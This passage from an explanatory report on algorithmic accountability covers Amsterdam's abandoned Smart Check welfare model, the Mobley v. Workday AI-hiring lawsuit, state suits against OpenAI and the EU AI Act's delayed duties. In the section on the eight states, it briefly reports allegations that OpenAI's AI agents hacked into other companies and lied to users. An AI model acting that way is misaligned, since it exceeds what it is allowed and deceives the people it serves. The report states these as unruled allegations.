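According to the City of Amsterdam's account of the consultation, the council's members objected that the model used year of birth, which they considered discriminatory; that it processed large amounts of personal data to find a few irregularities; and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council called the model "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

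The developers dropped age and some other variables and took more care over personal data, but did not follow the advice to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the full council would never have supported the project, because its members were too afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the council had distrusted it from the start.

The 3% figure is not enough to judge whether the model was proportionate. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave a recipient with a debt if nobody notices them for a year. Someone had to weigh that benefit against the intrusion, but Amsterdam's elected city council did not get the chance, because its members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had planned to begin it.

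### The pilot

Between April and August 2023 the city ran 1,582 real applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged 408 of the applications, or 26%.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others.

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
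| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Lighthouse Reports could not explain the reversal, and some of it may have been chance. If 200 of the 408 flags were wrong and half the applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean that about 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged. A fair model could easily produce a difference that large by chance in a single summer. The city's evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive, which seems right.

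The city and Lighthouse disagree about how well the model worked. The city concluded that the model appeared to do better than caseworkers, with fewer false alarms. Lighthouse found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. Nobody could compare the model with caseworkers judging the same applications, because the model had taken over the first screening. Lighthouse's account deserves more weight because Lighthouse published its data and code, whereas the city's summary gives no figures.

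The model probably produced the extra flags because its training data contained far too many problem cases. More than half the past cases used in training had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Raising the threshold above 0.56 would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily removed the bias.

De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. De Zwart advised the city in early November to end the project, and later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping it. He said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The council members endorsed his decision on 17 April 2024, after a technical briefing that two parties had requested. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

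Groot Wassink's stated reason was that the city could not exclude bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. The city had chosen a measure of fairness but apparently had not set the level of bias at which it would stop, so Groot Wassink had to decide after seeing the results.

### Did accountability work?

There is a good case that accountability worked in Amsterdam. The city tested its model before using it on anyone, tested it again in use, and stopped within months of a bad result. An alderman answered to elected representatives for the decision. Outsiders could check his account because the city had promptly released the model and its documentation when Lighthouse filed a public-records request. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so it ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned the totals.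 Lighthouse had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

Few governments are as open as Amsterdam. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of systems in use remain scarce. Bits of Freedom (2025) had to file public-records requests with ten Dutch municipalities for their impact assessments and bias analyses.

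The critics base their case on the order of events. The people the model would score objected in March 2022, before the city had used it on any live applications. Every expert reviewer whose approval was required gave it, and the pilot then produced the problem that the recipients had feared. De Zwart said the city had used every responsible-AI tool on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

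The recipients' views were probably not limited to one council. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as its example, describes a study in which offering a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

The critics are right that the bias tests could not address the recipients' main objection, because even a completely unbiased model would have processed everyone's data to find a few irregularities. The Participation Council could improve the model but not stop it, so recipients took part in the design without anyone being accountable to them. This does not justify giving the council's 15 appointed members a veto over a service with about 35,000 recipients, but the city would have done better to put their advice to the elected city council in 2022 and let it vote on whether to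 score applicants at all.

Smart Check's entry in the register correctly marks it as out of use. But after an update in September 2025, the entry still included two claims from before the pilot, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and that it selected applications better than staff. A resident who relied on the register would not learn why the city had abandoned the model.

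### Back to caseworkers

The city went back to having caseworkers screen applications, although its own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept, since many of de Zwart's criticisms applied to caseworkers too. Van der Vliet did not dispute that the old process discriminated, and said her council had always pointed this out. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

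A City of Amsterdam document describes efforts to limit bias in assessing applications, and a policy of treating a welfare application as a request for help. The city abolished the Participation Council in 2024.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. It does use simpler software for self-employed people who apply for support. According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, the software compares applicants' answers with other records and approves about 5% of applications automatically. Staff review the rest. De Zwart would go further, and has asked why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

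## Mobley v. Workday and other lawsuits

Someone who sues can force an organisation to respond. Amsterdam's welfare recipients could advise the city but not stop it, and New York's job applicants can complain to an agency that rarely acts. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to handle job applications, alleging that it had screened him out because of his race, age and disabilities. A federal judge has let him sue Workday instead of the employers that rejected him. But by December 2026 no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

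### How a lawsuit compels an answer

To sue in an American federal court, a person needs *standing*, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. They also need a law the defendant may have broken. Ana could not sue her bank merely because its score was wrong.

The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* describes this as a legal "So what?" The defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if every allegation were true. The judge therefore assumes the allegations are true when deciding the motion, so refusing to dismiss the case doesn't mean she believes them.

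If the case survives, it moves to *discovery*, in which each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other and question its witnesses under oath. The judge can punish a refusal. Buolamwini and Gebru could not make Microsoft hand over its training data, but a plaintiff with a relevant claim might. Much of what companies disclose this way stays confidential.

Finally, a judge or jury decides who is right. The court can award damages or issue an injunction, which orders the defendant to do something or to stop doing something.

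### Can applicants sue the vendor?

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. The Independent reports that he has a degree from Morehouse College and almost a decade of experience in finance, IT and customer service, and that he blames Workday's algorithms for more than 100 rejections over seven years. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies wrongdoing and, according to HR Leader, says it has an ongoing "risk-based review process" to check that its products comply with the law.

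Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him file an amended one. His main difficulty was that Workday would not have been his employer. Federal discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and the agents of employers, so he had to show that Workday was one of these. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws, supported him. Bloomberg Law's *Workday Should Face AI Bias Claims by Job Seeker EEOC Argues* (2024) reports the EEOC's argument that he had plausibly alleged that Workday was an employment agency.

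In July 2024 Lin rejected that argument because Mobley had not alleged that Workday found workers for employers. But she accepted that Workday could be an agent of employers if they handed its software their traditional job of rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company would not be liable in the same way if an employer used its product to filter out older applicants, since the spreadsheet plays no part in judging them. Lin also dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated on purpose, but she let Mobley argue that its tools had an unjustified discriminatory effect.

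The Mobley ruling applies to vendors, which New York's law on hiring tools leaves out. A flaw in one vendor's product can affect applicants at thousands of employers. Without vendor liability, the employer can blame the software, and the vendor can say it never hired or rejected anyone.

Workday has responded to the plaintiffs by describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". This argument has some merit, because a recruiter who reads every application alongside its score has not delegated much to Workday. But if the recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring applications, the software has rejected everyone else. Whether Workday acted as an agent therefore depends on how its customers used the software, which no court has yet examined.

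### Proving disparate impact without the model

A practice has a *disparate impact* if it applies the same rule to everyone but burdens one group more. The Supreme Court recognised this as a form of discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs, which kept out far more Black workers than white ones. It could not show that either requirement had much to do with the work. The workers did not have to prove that the company meant to exclude them.

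Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, the argument now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, but has to prove it.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served it as well with a smaller disparity.

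Age claims are harder to win, because an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

The plaintiff can take the first step without seeing the inside of a model, by comparing who applied with who got through. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 240 of 1,000 older ones, an impact ratio of 0.8. To find out whether this could be luck, a statistician divides the gap between the two rates by the amount such gaps typically vary by chance:

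(0.30 − 0.24) ÷ √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 3.0

Here 0.27 is the share of all applicants who advance, and 0.73 is the share who don't. A tool that treated the groups alike would produce a gap this large only about once in 400 attempts. Courts have often looked for a result of more than two or three standard deviations. If the tool had advanced 30 of 100 younger applicants and 24 of 100 older ones, the impact ratio would be the same, but the result would be just under one standard deviation, which proves very little. Mobley therefore needs records of many other applicants.

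Occasionally one applicant can expose a cruder rule, such as an age limit. Someone who applied twice to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, gave a more recent date of birth the second time and got an interview. The EEOC sued, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. Changing the birth date on a single application works well for detecting an explicit age limit, but it could easily fail to detect a model that gives older people slightly lower scores on average.

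### From one applicant to 15,000

On 16 May 2025 Lin let Mobley's lawyers invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. This made it a *collective action*, which covers only people who opt in. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed it was the first in the country over age discrimination by AI in hiring.

Workday objected that the group might be enormous. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". She thought the applicants could use the same evidence to show whether the system disadvantaged people over 40, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. But her order was preliminary, and Workday could argue after discovery that the applicants' situations were too different for a collective action.

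Workday next argued that the federal ban on age discrimination protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact (HR Dive). Two federal appeals courts had already taken that view, partly because the relevant clause mentions employees and not applicants. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. In June she also let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ended (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

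| Ruling | What it decided | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Applicants can sue a vendor as an employer's agent | Whether employers really delegated decisions to Workday |
| May 2025 | Older applicants can join the age claim | Whether their cases are similar enough for one trial |
| March 2026 | Applicants can claim disparate impact under federal age law | Whether an appeals court will agree |
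| June 2026 | The claims under California law can continue | Whether Workday broke that law |

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse that request and break up the existing collective. Its arguments, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), challenge the basis of the statistical method.

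Workday says the data from discovery do not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is right, the plaintiffs have not yet taken the first step in proving the age claim. They might estimate ages from graduation dates, but they would have to do so for younger applicants too, in order to compare them with older ones.

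Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. The lawsuit concerns three features that each customer chooses whether to switch on. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight compare applications with a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. In their statements, the plaintiffs describe applying to 112 employers that had enabled at least one of these features and nearly 500 that had enabled none. They report the same outcomes from both groups, either rejection or no reply.

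The last point is weaker than it sounds. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected or ignored them, so their outcomes would look alike whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would include everyone who applied, even those who got interviews. The employer count is more damaging because, if Workday's figure is right, fewer than one in five of those employers had switched on a feature that the lawsuit is about, and the applicants could not tell which employers had.

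Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants could still sue individually, but few would find a lawyer willing to take on a large software company over one rejected application.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

Mobley probably could not get the EEOC's support today. President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025 directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop relying on disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money.

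The order could not repeal the doctrine, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Lin let the older applicants join Mobley's case three weeks after Trump signed the order. People can still sue employers and vendors, and states can enforce their own laws. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records at no cost to the worker who complained, and it used to do so in disparate-impact cases. Applicants now have to find a lawyer who will pay for the statistical analysis and hope to recover the cost.

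### Eight states against OpenAI

State governments have been more active, though mostly against chatbot makers. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, but that each state filed separately in its own courts.

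The attorneys general sued under state consumer-protection laws, which broadly forbid companies to deceive customers or treat them unfairly. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said Iowa law lets her act for every Iowan a company has hurt. Nebraska's attorney general wanted Nebraska parents on the jury (Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). An attorney general generally does not need to have been personally injured to sue in such cases, and so avoids the problem Mobley's fellow plaintiffs have of showing that software scored them.

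The states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. They say it wins the trust of vulnerable users, including teenagers, by seeming agreeable and compassionate. They also accuse OpenAI of creating AI agents that hacked into other companies and lied to users. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states claim that OpenAI could have foreseen these harms but misled the public into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. No court has ruled on these allegations.

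OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, but Common Sense Media, which reviews products for children, found that some of its protections did not work as intended. The new version is relevant to what a court should order now, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's earlier statements about safety were true.

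The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, unlike the nonprofits that sued in November to halt frontier development. Florida sued first, in June, and sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It claims negligence and strict liability, meaning liability for a dangerous product without proof of carelessness, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). In September it asked for a temporary injunction, which could require changes to the product before a trial.

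To prove deception, a state has to compare what OpenAI told the public with the facts about ChatGPT's safety, without having to explain how the model produced a particular answer. OpenAI's internal test results and published system cards could therefore become some of the most important evidence.

### Cost, delay and settlements

A court can offer an affected person more than the forums in the earlier cases could. It can make an employer show how it weighs a score, which New York's applicants cannot do, and it can order compensation, which the Dutch ombudsman could not. Other judges may also follow its reasoning. Lin's agent ruling does not bind them, but vendors' lawyers have had to take it seriously.

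Using these powers is slow and expensive. The hearing in March 2027 will come four years after Mobley sued, and will decide only who can sue together. Workday did not cause all of the delay. In January 2026, Mobley's lawyers had to answer the judge's accusation that they had held up the case, and said they were looking for other firms to help (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026)). Even Iowa's government wanted outside help against OpenAI. Blankinship, the chief deputy attorney general, recommended a private law firm that would work for a contingent fee (a share of any winnings).

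Most lawsuits that survive this long end in a settlement. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, sued SafeRent, whose software had scored her application to rent a flat. She argued that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic tenants who paid with housing vouchers. In 2024 SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside body validated the score. Tenants got money and a changed product, which is more than most of the audits achieved. But SafeRent admitted nothing, and no court decided whether the score was discriminatory, so a tenant who sues another company has to start again. Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026, over social media and teenagers, ended a trial and also bound only Meta.

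### Does liability prevent harm?

Lawsuits can also help people who never sue, if companies take more care to avoid them. The usual argument comes from a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is worth taking if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a vendor could spend $200,000 on tests that would remove a 10% chance of causing applicants $5 million of harm. The tests would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, so they are worth running. A vendor that has to pay for the harm it causes will run them without a regulator telling it to.

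The argument assumes that victims discover the harm and can prove it. If they could do so only one time in five, the vendor would expect to pay $100,000 and would save money by skipping the tests. Applicants who don't know whether software scored them are in roughly this position. Collective actions raise the vendor's expected cost because one person's discovery can lead to payments to thousands. This is partly why Workday is fighting so hard to break this one up.

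Critics object that liability also discourages companies from keeping written records of problems. A test that finds bias can become the plaintiff's strongest evidence, and a company that knew about a problem and did nothing looks worse than one that never checked. Some employers in New York paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them. Companies can also have their lawyers commission a test, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results out of court.

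The objection is right about voluntary tests, but it applies less to some other records. An employer accused of disparate impact has to prove that its tool is related to the job, which is difficult without studies showing that the tool works. A company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit risks penalties from the judge. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. These rules help preserve a record of what a tool did to each applicant. They do not make vendors test for bias, and a vendor has the least reason to test when it suspects that the result would be bad.

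## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, will require many vendors to test their systems before selling them. It regulates risky AI somewhat as EU law regulates lifts or toys. The manufacturer shows that the product meets certain requirements, puts the CE mark on it, and answers to an authority that can take it off the market. But in July 2026, days before most of these duties were due to start, the EU postponed them.

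Suppose Ana's bank and its vendor are both in the EU. The Act calls the vendor a provider and the bank a deployer, and gives each its own duties, so neither can avoid responsibility just by blaming the other. If the bank puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, it takes on the provider's duties too (Article 25).

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI alone. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are either part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or serve a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or policing. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies people loans as an example of a high-risk use.

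A vendor can avoid the high-risk label for a listed use if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task (Article 6(3)). This exemption could become a loophole like New York's, but it doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as credit scoring does. The Act's definition of AI may exclude more systems, because it covers only those that infer how to produce an output. A formula that officials wrote by hand, like the one behind Robodebt, would probably fall outside the Act.

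### What the vendor must do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July changes left the vendor's main duties almost intact.

*Risk management* (Article 9) continues for as long as the system is in use. The vendor identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, such as a bank scoring business loans with a model meant for personal ones. It reduces the risks and tests the system against thresholds set beforehand. Amsterdam apparently never decided how much bias would make it stop, and Article 9 would have pushed it to decide. But the Act doesn't specify the thresholds. A vendor whose model wrongly gives low scores to 19% of reliable young women could judge that acceptable, if it were prepared to defend the judgement to a supervisor.

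*Data governance* (Article 10) requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The vendor must look for biases and for gaps, such as a lack of people with settled debts. New York's auditors often could not check for bias properly because they didn't know applicants' race. Article 4a lets a vendor process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias if no other data would work. The vendor must protect these data and delete them afterwards.

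The vendor must write technical documentation before selling the system (Article 11) and keep it for ten years (Article 18). The system must log events automatically (Article 12), and the vendor must keep any logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19). The vendor must also give the bank instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and limits and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups (Article 13). These instructions are much like a model card, but they are compulsory, and the vendor has to provide them only to its customers, not to the public.

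Finally, the vendor must design the system so that people can oversee and overrule it (Article 14), and make it appropriately accurate, robust and secure (Article 15).

### Who checks the vendor

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must do a *conformity assessment* (Article 43) to show that the system meets these requirements. Sometimes a state-approved outside organisation, called a notified body, must take part.

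| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
| --- | --- |
| Credit scoring, hiring, welfare and all other listed uses except biometrics | The vendor |
| Biometrics, if the vendor has fully applied the official technical standards | The vendor or a notified body, as the vendor chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

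The vendor of a credit-scoring system therefore assesses its own system. It signs a declaration that the system complies (Article 47) and adds the CE mark (Article 48). If it later modifies the system substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

Self-assessment has the same weakness in the EU as in Canada, but Europe may have too few competent outside assessors to examine every hiring tool and credit-scoring system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can extend outside assessment to other listed uses without a new law (Article 43(6)), but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. For now, the CE mark on a credit-scoring system means only that the vendor has declared that the system complies.

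The vendor must also register the system in a public EU database (Article 49). Public authorities have to register their use of such systems, but private banks do not. Ana could therefore look up the product but not find out that her bank uses it.

After release, the vendor must collect evidence on how well the system performs (Article 72) and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them (Article 73). Serious incidents include deaths, major damage, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Evidence that the system discriminated against an ethnic group would probably qualify, but one wrong entry about Ana's debt probably would not.

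The strongest check comes from the bank's financial supervisor, which normally also enforces the Act when the bank uses AI in its financial services (Article 74(6)). Unlike the readers of a model card, the authorities that enforce the Act are a forum in Bovens's full sense. They can see a vendor's documentation and training data, and its source code if those prove insufficient. They can order corrections or take a system off the market (Article 79). They can also act against a system that complies with the Act but endangers people's rights (Article 82).

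### What the bank must do

Article 26 contains most of the bank's duties. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who can see the score but can't change the decision does not meet this requirement. This duty does not require a person to review every refusal.

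The bank must also ensure that its input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, a requirement that is easier to apply to a group of applicants than to one applicant's file. Ana's right to have the entry about her old debt corrected comes from data protection law, not from the Act.

Under Article 26(11), the bank must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. A bank that never told Ana would be in breach and could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 99(4)).

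Before using the system for the first time, the bank must carry out a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* (Article 27). Most private companies don't have to do one, but the Act makes an exception for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. Ana's bank would have to describe:

- how it will use the system when deciding on loans
- for how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
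- the specific risks to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

A good assessment would recognise that old debt records are often wrong and explain how an applicant can get a record checked. The bank must send the result to its supervisor on a standard form, but doesn't have to publish it or wait for approval. Unlike Canadian departments, the bank doesn't calculate a score, so no answer automatically triggers a further safeguard. In similar cases, the bank can reuse an earlier assessment, including the vendor's.

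A bank that skips the assessment required by Article 27 may also face little or no penalty. Article 99(4) sets fines for breaches of Article 26 but does not mention Article 27. National governments must set penalties for breaches of the Act in general, so the consequences will depend on the country.

### What a refused customer can do

Anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority (Article 85). The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but it doesn't have to resolve the complainant's own case, such as whether they should get a loan.

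Ana can also demand an *explanation* from the bank (Article 86). The bank must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It might tell her that she scored 630 against a cut-off of 650, that an unpaid debt lowered her score the most, and that the clerk followed the score. She would then know which record to dispute. The right covers any decision based on the system's output that significantly affects her and that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, even if a person made the final decision. But Article 86 does not oblige the bank to reconsider, and Article 99(4) does not list failure to explain among the breaches that carry a fine.

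The Act's section on remedies gives her no right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new rules on defective products, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software. But they provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refused loan.

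Ana's remaining options are national law, such as the rules on discrimination, and group lawsuits. Article 110 adds the Act to the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce in court on behalf of many people. These organisations can seek an order to stop a breach and, in some cases, compensation. This would spare Ana the cost of suing alone, but an organisation can't sue over a duty that has not taken effect yet.

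### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses would have started. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
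| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including labels on deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

The dates for the bans already in force and the rules for general-purpose models did not change. Companies with generative systems already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark those systems' output as artificial.

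The delay covers Articles 6 to 27, apart from one paragraph about guidelines, but not the articles on complaints and explanations, which have applied since August 2026. Ana might therefore demand an explanation now. The bank could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the article classifying credit scoring as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The bank's reading seems more likely to succeed, although a court could disagree.

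The delay also enlarged an exemption for older systems. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030, but private companies have no deadline. The European Parliament and Council made clear that the exemption covers a whole type and model, not just the copies already sold.

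If the vendor released version 3.2 of its loan model in March 2026 and kept the design the same, it could sell that version to a new bank in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, and applicants there might have no right to an explanation under the Act. Vendors retrain credit models fairly often, which limits the exemption if retraining counts as a significant change, but the amended text doesn't settle whether it does. For customers, this exemption could easily matter more than the sixteen-month delay.

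Some other changes weakened the Act. A vendor that considers its listed system not high-risk still has to register it, but no longer has to summarise its reasons in the database. The authorities can ask for the full reasoning, but journalists and applicants can't. Machinery moved from the Act's main regime to its own safety law, which the Commission has to update with comparable requirements. The regulation also softened Article 4's duty on staff AI literacy.

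Fines are now lower for some medium-sized companies. Take a vendor with 400 employees and an annual turnover of €100 million. Before July its maximum fine for breaching its main duties was the higher of two amounts:

€15 million or 3% × €100 million = €3 million

The company could therefore have had to pay up to €15 million. It now counts as a "small mid-cap", so its maximum is the lower amount, €3 million.

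The regulation strengthened other parts of the Act. Besides introducing the new bans, it gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises, order access to systems and fine companies for breaching any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) leaves out. Financial supervisors, rather than the office, still oversee AI that banks provide for their own financial services. Deployers may now also use sensitive data to look for bias, so Ana's bank could check whether the system disadvantages an ethnic group, although this change doesn't require it to.

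### What protects customers until then

Ana already has rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. She can ask the bank for the data it holds about her (Article 15) and have mistakes corrected (Article 16). If her real problem is a wrong entry about a debt, these rights may help her more than anything in the AI Act.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank, for example, may make such a decision about a customer only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the customer's explicit consent. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer get a person involved, give their side and contest the result.

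Companies long seemed able to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off each one. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A vendor that calculates scores for a bank could be in the same position.

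The court went further in 2025, in a case involving the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had actually used her data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not. Ana, for example, could learn that she would have got the loan if the debt had been marked as paid. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

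If Ana wants the van for private use rather than for a business, she has another right under the EU's new directive on consumer credit, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If the lender uses automated processing to assess her, she can ask for a human to explain the assessment and review the decision. This right also covers decisions that are only partly automated, but it depends on her country having put the directive into national law.

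The GDPR also lets people claim compensation, which the AI Act does not. Under Article 82, a company that breaks the GDPR has to pay for the harm this causes, including distress. Ana would have to prove that the bank broke the GDPR and that this harmed her. She might be able to do so if the bank had ignored her request to correct the debt record and she then had to take a more expensive loan.

These rights make the delay less serious for Ana. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will add little for a consumer who can use the credit directive. It will add more for people no special law protects, such as a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who looked at a score. But Ana's existing rights mostly help individuals who already suspect a problem. They don't require the vendor to test its model on people with settled debts or to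 give the results to a banking supervisor.

### Was the delay justified?

The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act uses phrases such as "sufficiently representative", which a vendor can't easily turn into a test. The official standards are meant to supply those tests, and a vendor that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover (Article 40). The European bodies writing the standards missed their original deadline in 2025, and many national authorities were late too. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would raise costs without good reason.

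Civil-society groups opposed the delay because it would leave people unprotected from systems that the EU had already decided were dangerous enough to regulate. A bank that scores 2,000 applicants a month, for example, will score 32,000 during the extra sixteen months without the notice or impact assessment that the Act requires. The EU's data protection authorities were also worried about the delay and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

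Their suggestion seems right. The lack of standards was an obstacle for biometric systems, because a vendor without standards to follow must use a notified body, and few existed. It was a weaker reason to delay the rules on credit scoring, where the vendor assesses itself with or without standards, although without them it would have had to guess what an authority would later accept. It hardly explains why a bank needs until December 2027 to tell applicants that it uses a scoring system. The EU could have postponed the technical requirements and kept the bank's duty to notify applicants.

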